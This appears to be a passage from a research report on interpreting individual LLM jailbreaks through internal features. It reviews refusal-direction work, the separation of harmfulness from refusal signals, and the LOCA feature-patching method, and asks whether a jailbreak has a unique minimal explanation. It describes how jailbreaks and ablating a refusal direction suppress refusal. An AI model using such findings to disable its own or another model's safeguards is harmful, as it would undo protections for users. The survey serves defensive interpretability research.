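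The top-ranked features may not form a flipping set. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an experiment on four successful jailbreaks. For each one, the researchers zeroed the three features that had strengthened most compared with the plain request. This did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features that can compensate for one another. But they tried only one group of three features per jailbreak, so the ranking may have picked the wrong ones.

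An analyst could fairly easily borrow a technique from recourse. Several methods in the 2023 review get varied results by repeating a search while excluding earlier results, and the analyst could rerun LOCA without the features in the first flipping set. On the five patches, a search that returned {A} could go on to return {B}, and then either {C, D} or {C, E}. It could not return both of the last two, because they share C, so the analyst would have three non-overlapping explanations and miss the fourth.

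## How a single jailbreak is explained by changes to internal features

Before researchers explained individual jailbreaks, they looked for one mechanism behind every refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. They found that a direction computed this way controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

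Later work makes it hard to explain every jailbreak as a weakening of the refusal direction.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found whole regions of them. They describe each region as a cone,

$$\{\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N:\ \lambda_i\ge 0\}$$

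without the zero point, where $b_1,\dots,b_N$ are perpendicular directions. Any mixture of these directions with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, especially in small models. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so an analyst who reports "the" refusal direction has picked one of many.

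These directions may all be aspects of a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on one of two perpendicular directions, the activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along the other. They therefore adopted a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if intervening on either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden fully distinct mechanisms.

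Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds, for lack of information, or because a model can't do what the user asks. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of the 11 still had much the same effect. The models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. This is partly a ceiling effect, because at the strengths used in the main comparison, most of the directions made the models refuse almost everything. But Joad and colleagues also found that the directions draw on a shared core of sparse-autoencoder features, which would explain why they behave alike.

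### Harmfulness without refusal

A refusal direction might represent that a request is harmful, or it might only trigger a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of signal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's request, the activations mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the full prompt, which includes the chat format's fixed text, they mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

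Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

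Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *HARC* (2026) compares three types of jailbreak. Role-play weakened only the refusal signal, and disguising the request as code weakened both. Automated rewriting weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. This last result is hard to explain with a single refusal direction. At some layers, the directions for harmfulness and refusal merge into one, so an analyst's findings may depend on the layer examined.

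### Searching for individual features

A direction summarises a mechanism but doesn't identify the concepts involved. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for individual features in a Gemma and a Llama model. They shortlisted the 10 features at each layer closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 from that shortlist with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. They call these 20 a "minimal feature set", but they chose the number by trying several values, so the set need not be minimal in any of the senses defined earlier. They also acknowledge that the shortlist could miss important features that don't resemble the refusal direction.

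Their results support the separation of harmfulness from refusal. A few features appeared in the sets for all seven harm categories they studied, and these had the most direct effect on refusal. Other features were specific to a category, such as violence or drugs, and seemed to feed into the shared ones. In successful jailbreaks, the shared features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less in Llama than on a plainly worded version of the same request. The drops were only 18% and 10% in failed jailbreaks.

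Other studies also find that jailbreaks suppress such features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* lists its top 25 features, all of which became weaker under jailbreaks, although the second-ranked one has no discernible meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reports no clear correlation between suppression and success across 30 attacks, which seems to conflict with this finding. But its comparison prompts were harmless, such as a request for a cake recipe, so features that respond to harm would have had little activity to suppress.

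Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked earlier in the network. They measured how strongly the activations of a small Gemma model pointed along the refusal direction at layer 15, then used gradients to find features at layer 5 that would increase this. They wrote three harmless prompts close to the border between compliance and refusal. The model answered all three, but adding any one of several features made it refuse:

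| Harmless request | Features that were each enough for refusal |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | Sexual content; sexual violence; domination |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death; infectious disease; apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam; hiding; fake |

Each feature is a flipping set by itself, so each prompt has at least three flipping sets tied for smallest. This is direct evidence that a refusal in a real language model can have more than one minimal explanation.

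The experiment by Lee and colleagues is limited as evidence about jailbreaks because they chose prompts that the model could easily be made to refuse. They also added each feature at every token of the prompt, usually at the highest strength recorded for it in other text, which may have put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

The refusals also differed. With the infectious disease feature, the model warned about a potentially dangerous pathogen, and with the scam feature, it refused to explain how to scam people. The features in each row are tied as explanations of why the model didn't refuse, but some of the ties may disappear if an analyst asks why it didn't give a particular refusal.

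### How LOCA builds an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja ask the second kind of question, at least in principle. Their method, LOCA, starts from a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, and tries to recover the refusal.

The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first matches each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original. It repeats or skips tokens in the original request until the lengths match. The text after the request is the same in both prompts, so LOCA pairs those tokens directly.

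LOCA also measures how far the jailbroken model is from refusing. Let $p_o$ be the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to the original request, and $p_j$ the corresponding probabilities for the jailbreak. LOCA uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)$, which I'll call the gap. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

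Each candidate patch changes one feature at one token. In the firearms example from the start of this report, the prompt had more than 600 tokens and the dictionary more than 125,000 features, which makes tens of millions of candidates. LOCA can't run the model on each, so it estimates their effects with a first-order score:

$$d(i,v)=\Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^{\top}v\Big]\Big[(h_{o,M(i)}-h_{j,i})^{\top}v\Big]$$

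Here $v$ is the feature's direction, $h_{j,i}$ contains the activations at token $i$ of the jailbreak, and $h_{o,M(i)}$ contains those at the matching token of the original. The first bracket is how quickly the gap changes as the activations move along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move them. For example, if the gap shrinks by 0.5 per unit and the patch would move the activations by 1.5 units, the score is −0.75.

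The search then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the token and feature with the lowest score, meaning the largest predicted reduction in the gap.
2. Patch that feature at that token, replacing $h_{j,i}$ with $h_{j,i}+v\,v^{\top}(h_{o,M(i)}-h_{j,i})$. This copies the original's value along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.
3. Run the model with all the patches so far, and recompute every score.

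The explanation is the list of patches made until the model's most likely first token matches that of the original refusal.

Patching one feature can also affect others. Autoencoder feature directions aren't generally perpendicular, so moving the activations along one also moves them along similar ones. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a patch that moves the activations by 1.5 along the first also moves them by 1.2 along the second. LOCA would list only the first, even if patching the second would have worked almost as well.

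LOCA copies values from the refused run, so it can also restore a feature that the jailbreak has turned off. The method in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* is designed to find such features.

### Results on four models

Kumar and Ahuja used a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. For each model, they kept the test cases in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded.

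| Model | Eligible cases | Layer from which refusal generally returned | Average patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 | 36 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 10 | 12 |

The experiments covered only 140 of the Gemma 3 cases to save computing time. The caption to the main results table refers to just 50 jailbreaks, so some of the averages may come from fewer cases than the table suggests.

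Kumar and Ahuja also adapted the methods of Yeo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues to the same task. Neither method was designed to build a short list of patches at particular tokens, and both generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. They average their gradients over the tokens and rank all the candidates once, while LOCA scores each token separately and updates the scores after every patch. When these two improvements were removed from LOCA, it did worse on Gemma 2. LOCA is clearly better than the alternatives at finding short lists, but none of these methods shows how short a list could be.

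LOCA gives a separate explanation at each layer, so the results also bear on whether a jailbreak has a unique explanation. The Llama model has autoencoders at seven of the layers tested, and LOCA's success rate within 20 patches reached 100% at the second of these, layer 7. If the rate stayed at 100% in later layers, every Llama jailbreak in the test has at least six explanations, one for each layer with an autoencoder from layer 7 onwards.

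These may not be six different reasons, because a change at layer 15 may be the later effect of a change at layer 7. Explanations close to the output may be less informative, since patches there can change the answer without revealing much about how the model produced it.

### Judging refusal by one token

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first token is right. This takes much less compute than generating a full answer after every patch, but the test can be wrong. Kumar and Ahuja describe a jailbreak in which the model began by declining the request and then complied. The original refusal and the jailbroken answer began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 successful jailbreaks of Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 of Gemma 2 (5.5%). In such cases the gap can be tiny from the start, so LOCA has almost nothing to reduce. Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of these cases come from a few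 types of jailbreak, so an analyst can anticipate them.

An automated grader also judged whether complete answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks were harmful. LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the other two methods did. But this test applied all 20 patches, whereas the explanation for a typical Llama jailbreak contains only six to eight, so it doesn't show that those few patches are enough to make the model refuse throughout its answer. The model might start with "I" and then help anyway. Generating full answers with only the listed patches would test this directly.

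### Two explanations of the same jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja print complete explanations only for the firearms jailbreak. The table lists the patches in the order LOCA selected them, with the gap remaining after each.

| Layer | Token | What the feature responds to | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The word "assistant" in the chat format | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Closing bracket and full stop | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
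| 3 | First part of "fabricating" | Generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | The word "assistant" in the chat format | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | Closing bracket and full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | Harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

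Each layer's autoencoder has its own dictionary, so explanations at different layers can't share features. The lack of shared features between these two explanations is therefore weaker evidence of multiplicity than it seems. However, both tokens patched at layer 11 also appear in the layer 3 list.

The layer 3 patches may restore refusal by causing the same two changes at layer 11. The two lists would then describe one mechanism at two depths, as Kumar and Ahuja suggest. Or the patches might restore refusal in another way, leaving the code feature at layer 11 as strong as before. Applying the five patches at layer 3 and measuring the two features at layer 11 would show which is true, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report this measurement.

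We can't settle the question from the labels. None of the layer 3 labels mentions code, and it is hard to see why features for website logins or chemical companies would matter to a request about firearms. Kumar and Ahuja found the early layers slow and error-prone to interpret, and they largely blame the autoencoders. Across 28,000 Llama patches, LOCA's predicted changes in the gap had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes, but its errors were largest at layer 3.

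The explanations also differ in how well they recover the refusal. Both produce the right first token, but the gap left at layer 3 is ten times the gap left at layer 11. An analyst who required a gap below 0.1 would accept the two patches at layer 11 but need more at layer 3. The length of an explanation therefore depends partly on the analyst's stopping criterion.

### Matching tokens at random

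Kumar and Ahuja also tried other ways of matching tokens. In one test on Llama, they paired each token of the jailbreak request with a random token of the original request, and LOCA did about as well as before. They found this counterintuitive and hypothesized that most tokens in the original request carry similar safety information, so copying from almost any of them works.

LOCA's patches still work when tokens are matched at random. This is reassuring because the method's success doesn't depend on an arbitrary matching rule, but it makes the patches harder to interpret. With sensible matching, one could say that a patch gives a token the value it would have had if the model had recognised the request. That is harder to say when the value comes from an unrelated token.

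Kumar and Ahuja compared how well the matching schemes worked, but not whether they led to the same features, so the explanation may not be unique. Two schemes could each need about six patches but use entirely different ones. In the firearms example, the first patch at layer 11 has the same replacement value under every scheme, because it applies to a token in the fixed text. The second applies to a token in the request, so its value depends on the scheme, and a different value could have made another feature a better choice.

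### What LOCA can call minimal

LOCA only adds patches. It never checks whether an earlier patch has become unnecessary, and Kumar and Ahuja describe no search for alternative sets of patches.

Because LOCA stops as soon as refusal returns, the last patch is necessary given the others. Undoing it puts the model back in the previous state, in which it had not yet refused. The set of patches is therefore quasi-minimal, the weakest of the four grades. LOCA guarantees nothing stronger unless the explanation has only one patch, in which case it is a smallest explanation.

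If patches added up, as in the invented five-patch example, and the scores were exact, LOCA would find a smallest flipping set by always taking the most effective patch. But real patches seem to interact, which is probably why recomputing the scores helps. Suppose refusal takes 3 points. Patch P supplies 2, while Q and R supply half a point each alone but 3 together. LOCA would take P first, then Q and R, and report all three, although Q and R would have been enough.

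For the firearms jailbreak, a few extra runs would clear up most of the doubt about whether the explanations are minimal. At layer 11, the harmful-request patch alone did not restore refusal, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report testing the code patch alone. If the code patch alone restored refusal, the explanation would shrink to one patch, and this example would no longer support their claim that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept. If it didn't, the pair would be subset-minimal. At layer 3, four runs, each leaving out one of the first four patches and keeping the rest, would show whether the set is locally minimal. Establishing subset-minimality without assuming monotonicity would take 26 runs, one for each combination that LOCA didn't already try. Since LOCA can select 20 patches in about seven seconds, these checks should be quick.

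Even a fully pruned explanation could be one of many. At every step, LOCA selects the best of millions of candidates, and Kumar and Ahuja don't report how close the second-best score was. If the two best scores at the first step were −0.75 and −0.74, the difference would mean very little, but starting with the other patch could lead to a completely different list. Forcing LOCA to start with the second-best patch might reveal this, but rerunning it with the same settings wouldn't, because it would select the same patch again.

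## Alternative sets of components that flip the same answer in language models

Kumar and Ahuja didn't search for alternatives to LOCA's explanations, but other researchers have searched for alternative explanations in smaller models and on harmless tasks. Some count sets of components that flip an answer, and others count circuits that preserve a behaviour.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

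Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. A full explanation had to specify *where* in the network the computation happens and *what* algorithm it follows, meaning which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the neurons implement. Interpretability researchers tackle these questions in one of two orders, and Méloux and colleagues tested both:

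- *Where, then what.* They first looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.
- *What, then where.* They started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To check a match, they swapped activations between inputs and saw whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

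They repeated this on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. With the first strategy, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest. With the second, it rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, though only up to four gates.

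These counts probably overstate the number of *minimal* explanations. Any circuit with perfect accuracy qualified, so a small circuit and the same circuit with a useless connection added would count as two. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits would have left more than one explanation.

It is hard to know how far the result extends to larger networks, because nobody can try every circuit in them. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they searched.

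### A group of neurons that passes the usual checks

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, counted the alternative sets of components that flip the same answer in pretrained language models. The study started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

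The demonstration shows that the group of 18 neurons matters, but four of them might have been enough, or a different four might have worked equally well. Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because 12 neurons have only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test every one.

In the first of two studies, a small Qwen model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons with a large effect on the *margin*, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the alternative. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the neurons' separate effects almost exactly matched their combined effect. Groups chosen on these questions also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

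Zeroing the neurons removed a roughly constant signal that the model needs for all these capital questions, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris in particular. The result is therefore not good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12.

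No subset in this study even halved the margin, so the study isn't direct evidence about sets that flip the answer. It does suggest a useful check for jailbreak explanations. An analyst could copy the patched values from a different refused request. If refusal still returned, the patches would reveal little about why the model failed on the jailbroken request.

### Flipping "Scar" to "Simba"

In the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", the model must identify Simba, then Scar. Yavuz tested three models, each on only the questions it could answer with a clear margin. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). A subset of these neurons is a flipping set if patching it makes the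 model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Median size | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint minimal sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. In 26 of the 28 flipped cases, the model also began its written response with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

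Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest flipping set had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, at least two subset-minimal flipping sets had no neurons in common.

The remaining 11 cases may not have a unique explanation, since minimal sets can differ and still overlap. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz checked four sets of four neurons that flip the answer, and all four sets contained the same two neurons. Similarly, {C, D} and {C, E} in the five-patch example are different explanations that share C.

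These results depend on exact definitions. Yavuz first tested minimality by removing one neuron at a time, which establishes only local minimality, and later corrected the analysis to rule out every smaller subset. Changing how exact ties between the two answers were treated lowered the Qwen count from four questions to three.

### Alternatives are commoner when the model is unsure

Disjoint flipping sets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and the questions with small margins may differ in other ways, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

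It is to be expected, though, because the neurons' effects roughly added up, much like the points in the five-patch example. If they added up exactly, two disjoint sets that each overcame the margin would together have an effect of more than twice the margin, so the full group would need an effect about that large. In practice, slightly less can be enough, because a subset's effect was only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The median effect of the full group was 1.52 times the margin in Qwen, 1.89 times in Llama and 1.82 times in Gemma. Qwen, which had the lowest figure, also had the fewest questions with disjoint sets.

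By the same reasoning, the number of alternatives depends on how many neurons an analyst considers. A group of 24 would usually have a larger total effect than a group of 12, so it could contain more disjoint sets. Yavuz's 17 cases are therefore a minimum, and the "smallest" sets are the smallest only within the chosen 12 neurons.

For jailbreaks, this would mean explanations have the most alternatives when the model only just complied. The number of alternative sets may also depend on how an analyst defines the flip. A test that requires only the first token of a refusal is easier to pass than one that requires the whole refusal, so more sets should pass it.

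### Which other questions the neurons affect

An explanation of a single answer is more useful if it also applies to similar questions. Yavuz ranked all the subsets by their effect on the original wording and again for rephrased versions, and the rankings were almost identical (median correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The same neurons had little effect on a different two-step question, where patching the full group shifted the margin by a median of 9% to 18% of its size, compared with 152% to 189% on the question Yavuz had selected them for.

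So these groups are more specific than those in the first study, but not completely. When Yavuz patched the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, whether or not the patch supplies "Simba".

Yavuz tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on no more than 11 questions each, and applied patches only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz selected neurons partly for their individual effects, so the groups may miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from the margin and didn't check them by generating answers, so some might change the preferred first token without producing a sensible answer.

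### Backup components

One possible cause of multiple explanations is redundancy, where more than one component can do the same job. The best-known example involves *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Three "name mover" heads normally help it do so. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

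In *self-repair*, backup components take over when the primary ones are removed, which can hide important components from an analyst. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in tests of the intact model. They therefore measure how much each attention head matters before and after removing the primary heads, and look for heads that become more important. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model.

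*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports a similar pattern in refusal, where some redundant features stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed.

Redundancy can give a successful jailbreak several minimal explanations while leaving a refusal with only one. Suppose that either of two features is enough to make a model refuse. A successful jailbreak must have suppressed both, and restoring either one brings the refusal back, so the jailbreak has two disjoint flipping sets with one feature each. When the model refuses, the only minimal change that would make it comply is suppressing both features. Adding more safeguards of this kind could make the model harder to jailbreak, but it would also give each successful jailbreak more minimal explanations.

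Not all self-repair comes from backups that switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it comes from components that were already working against the main signal. When an analyst removes that signal, the opposition fades too, and the model seems to recover. To test this, they weakened the signal gradually instead of deleting it. For a downstream component $r$, they found that its contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

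$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The term $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. A backup that switches on should instead do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, then start contributing.

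In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 components the signal could reach responded to it reliably, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. On the GPT-2 naming task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal.

Both explanations may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the copied answer almost stopped doing so. The difference between these two kinds of head matters when interpreting a flipping set, because a backup is a second way to do the job, while an opposing component is part of how the model normally arrives at its answer.

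### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that backups can't account for all the alternatives they found. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the naming task even when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They also found pairs of circuits with little overlap on eight other benchmark tasks.

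The two circuits shared roughly twice as many connections as chance would produce, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. There were about 32,500 connections to choose from, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

The connections that the two circuits share also seem to matter. Without the first circuit's connections, the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still had 1,193 of the second circuit's connections. If adding connections never broke a working circuit, this result would mean that the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first. Adding connections might break a working circuit in a real network, but these two circuits are still poor evidence for two fully separate mechanisms.

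In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Still, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have had no connections in common. These 11 connections alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and Chen and colleagues reduced them to three that achieved 86.7%.

They then removed these three connections from the full model in every combination. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three possible pairs are therefore equally small ways to break the behaviour, and no connection belongs to all three pairs. This is odd because the connections form a single chain from input to output, so removing any one should be enough to break the behaviour.

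Whether this core is indispensable depends on how broadly one defines the task. When Chen and colleagues removed the three connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. In new searches that excluded these connections, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the task into two sentence types by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each type without the core. One jailbreak prompt is a much narrower target than either sentence type, so it may have even more alternatives.

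Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect alternatives. If each connection adds something to the model's final scores, two circuits give the same answer whenever their totals are close enough. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the number of connections that near-matches are unavoidable. For example, 20 connections have over a million subsets, so if all their totals lie between 0 and 100, at least 11 of those totals must be within 0.001 of one another. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers under simplifying assumptions, including that contributions add up approximately.

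They conclude that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally. The evidence for that is weaker, because setting 96% of a network's connections to zero is a drastic intervention, and a circuit that can perform the task under those conditions may not be the one that normally performs it.

### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

An important objection to all these counts is that different components may carry out the same mechanism. In Yavuz's second study, for example, the model may spread a single "Simba" signal over many neurons. Patching either of two disjoint sets would then strengthen the same signal, so explanations that list different neurons would describe the same event. The near-additive effects fit this account.

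Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) test this idea for circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. (Jingcheng Niu also worked on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) They used a copying task in which part of a random word sequence repeats and the model has to continue it as before. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control as a fifth condition. To find each circuit, they ran a greedy search that removes connections whose removal barely changes the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

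The circuits looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections on average. But two circuits from the *same* band shared only 39%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. And despite these differences, the circuits did nearly the same job:

- A circuit's accuracy on other conditions was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower, on average, than on the condition it came from.
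- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.
- In those models, when the researchers patched in activations from a prompt in another band, the model gave that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Patching between prompts in the same band worked equally well, to within 0.4 percentage points.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

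Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same contrast between structure and function in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement. They call it *phantom specialisation* and conclude that structural differences alone do not show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

The connections common to *all* five conditions performed much worse than those common to at least three, recovering only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. An analyst who used only the connections common to all five would have wrongly concluded that the circuits shared very little of the computation.

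One of the paper's headline figures is less informative than it seems. The paper reports that connections specific to one band raise accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. But in every model, the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit. This suggests that the "specific" connections included all those outside the core. Many of these also appear in other bands' circuits, so they would help there too. The direct comparison of full circuits doesn't have this problem, but its averages don't show one exception. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the more common bands had only 72% on rare words.

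A more basic limit is that these tests only check whether rare and common words need different mechanisms. If a model had two independent ways of copying that both worked for every word, circuits for either one would perform well in every band. The control experiment doesn't cover this possibility, because its two rules gave different answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out several independent pathways. But removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others, so no separate pathway took over. On this task, the evidence favours overlapping routes through a common core.

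How a circuit is tested also affects how many circuits seem to work. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the search didn't select. Doing so raised the accuracy of the largest model's universal core by 85 percentage points. This looser test can make incomplete circuits look like valid alternatives.

### What would count as the same mechanism

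Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose formally defining two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the activations of one model's variants resemble one another more than they resemble those of the other model's variants.

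The method was tested on 600 small networks that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each network used one of six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. Whether two networks share a mechanism can therefore be a matter of degree, and an analyst has to decide whether two ways of sorting count as one mechanism or two.

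Sun and Toneva compare whole models, whereas an analyst with two sets that flip the same answer has one model and one prompt. A more direct test would intervene on the first set while holding the second at its original, jailbroken values. If refusal no longer returned, the first set would be working through the second, and the two would describe one mechanism at different stages. If refusal did return, the analyst could repeat the test with the sets swapped. Even if refusal returned both times, the two sets might still act on the same signal later in the network, so the analyst would also need to compare the activations each produces there. Checking whether both sets restore refusal on the same other prompts would also help.

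### The missing count for jailbreaks

None of these studies enumerates the alternative flipping sets for a jailbreak. Méloux and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Bayat Makou and colleagues count circuits that preserve a behaviour. Yavuz counts flipping sets, but for factual questions in base models, which have no safety training. The nearest evidence about refusal is Lee and colleagues' experiment on three borderline but harmless prompts.

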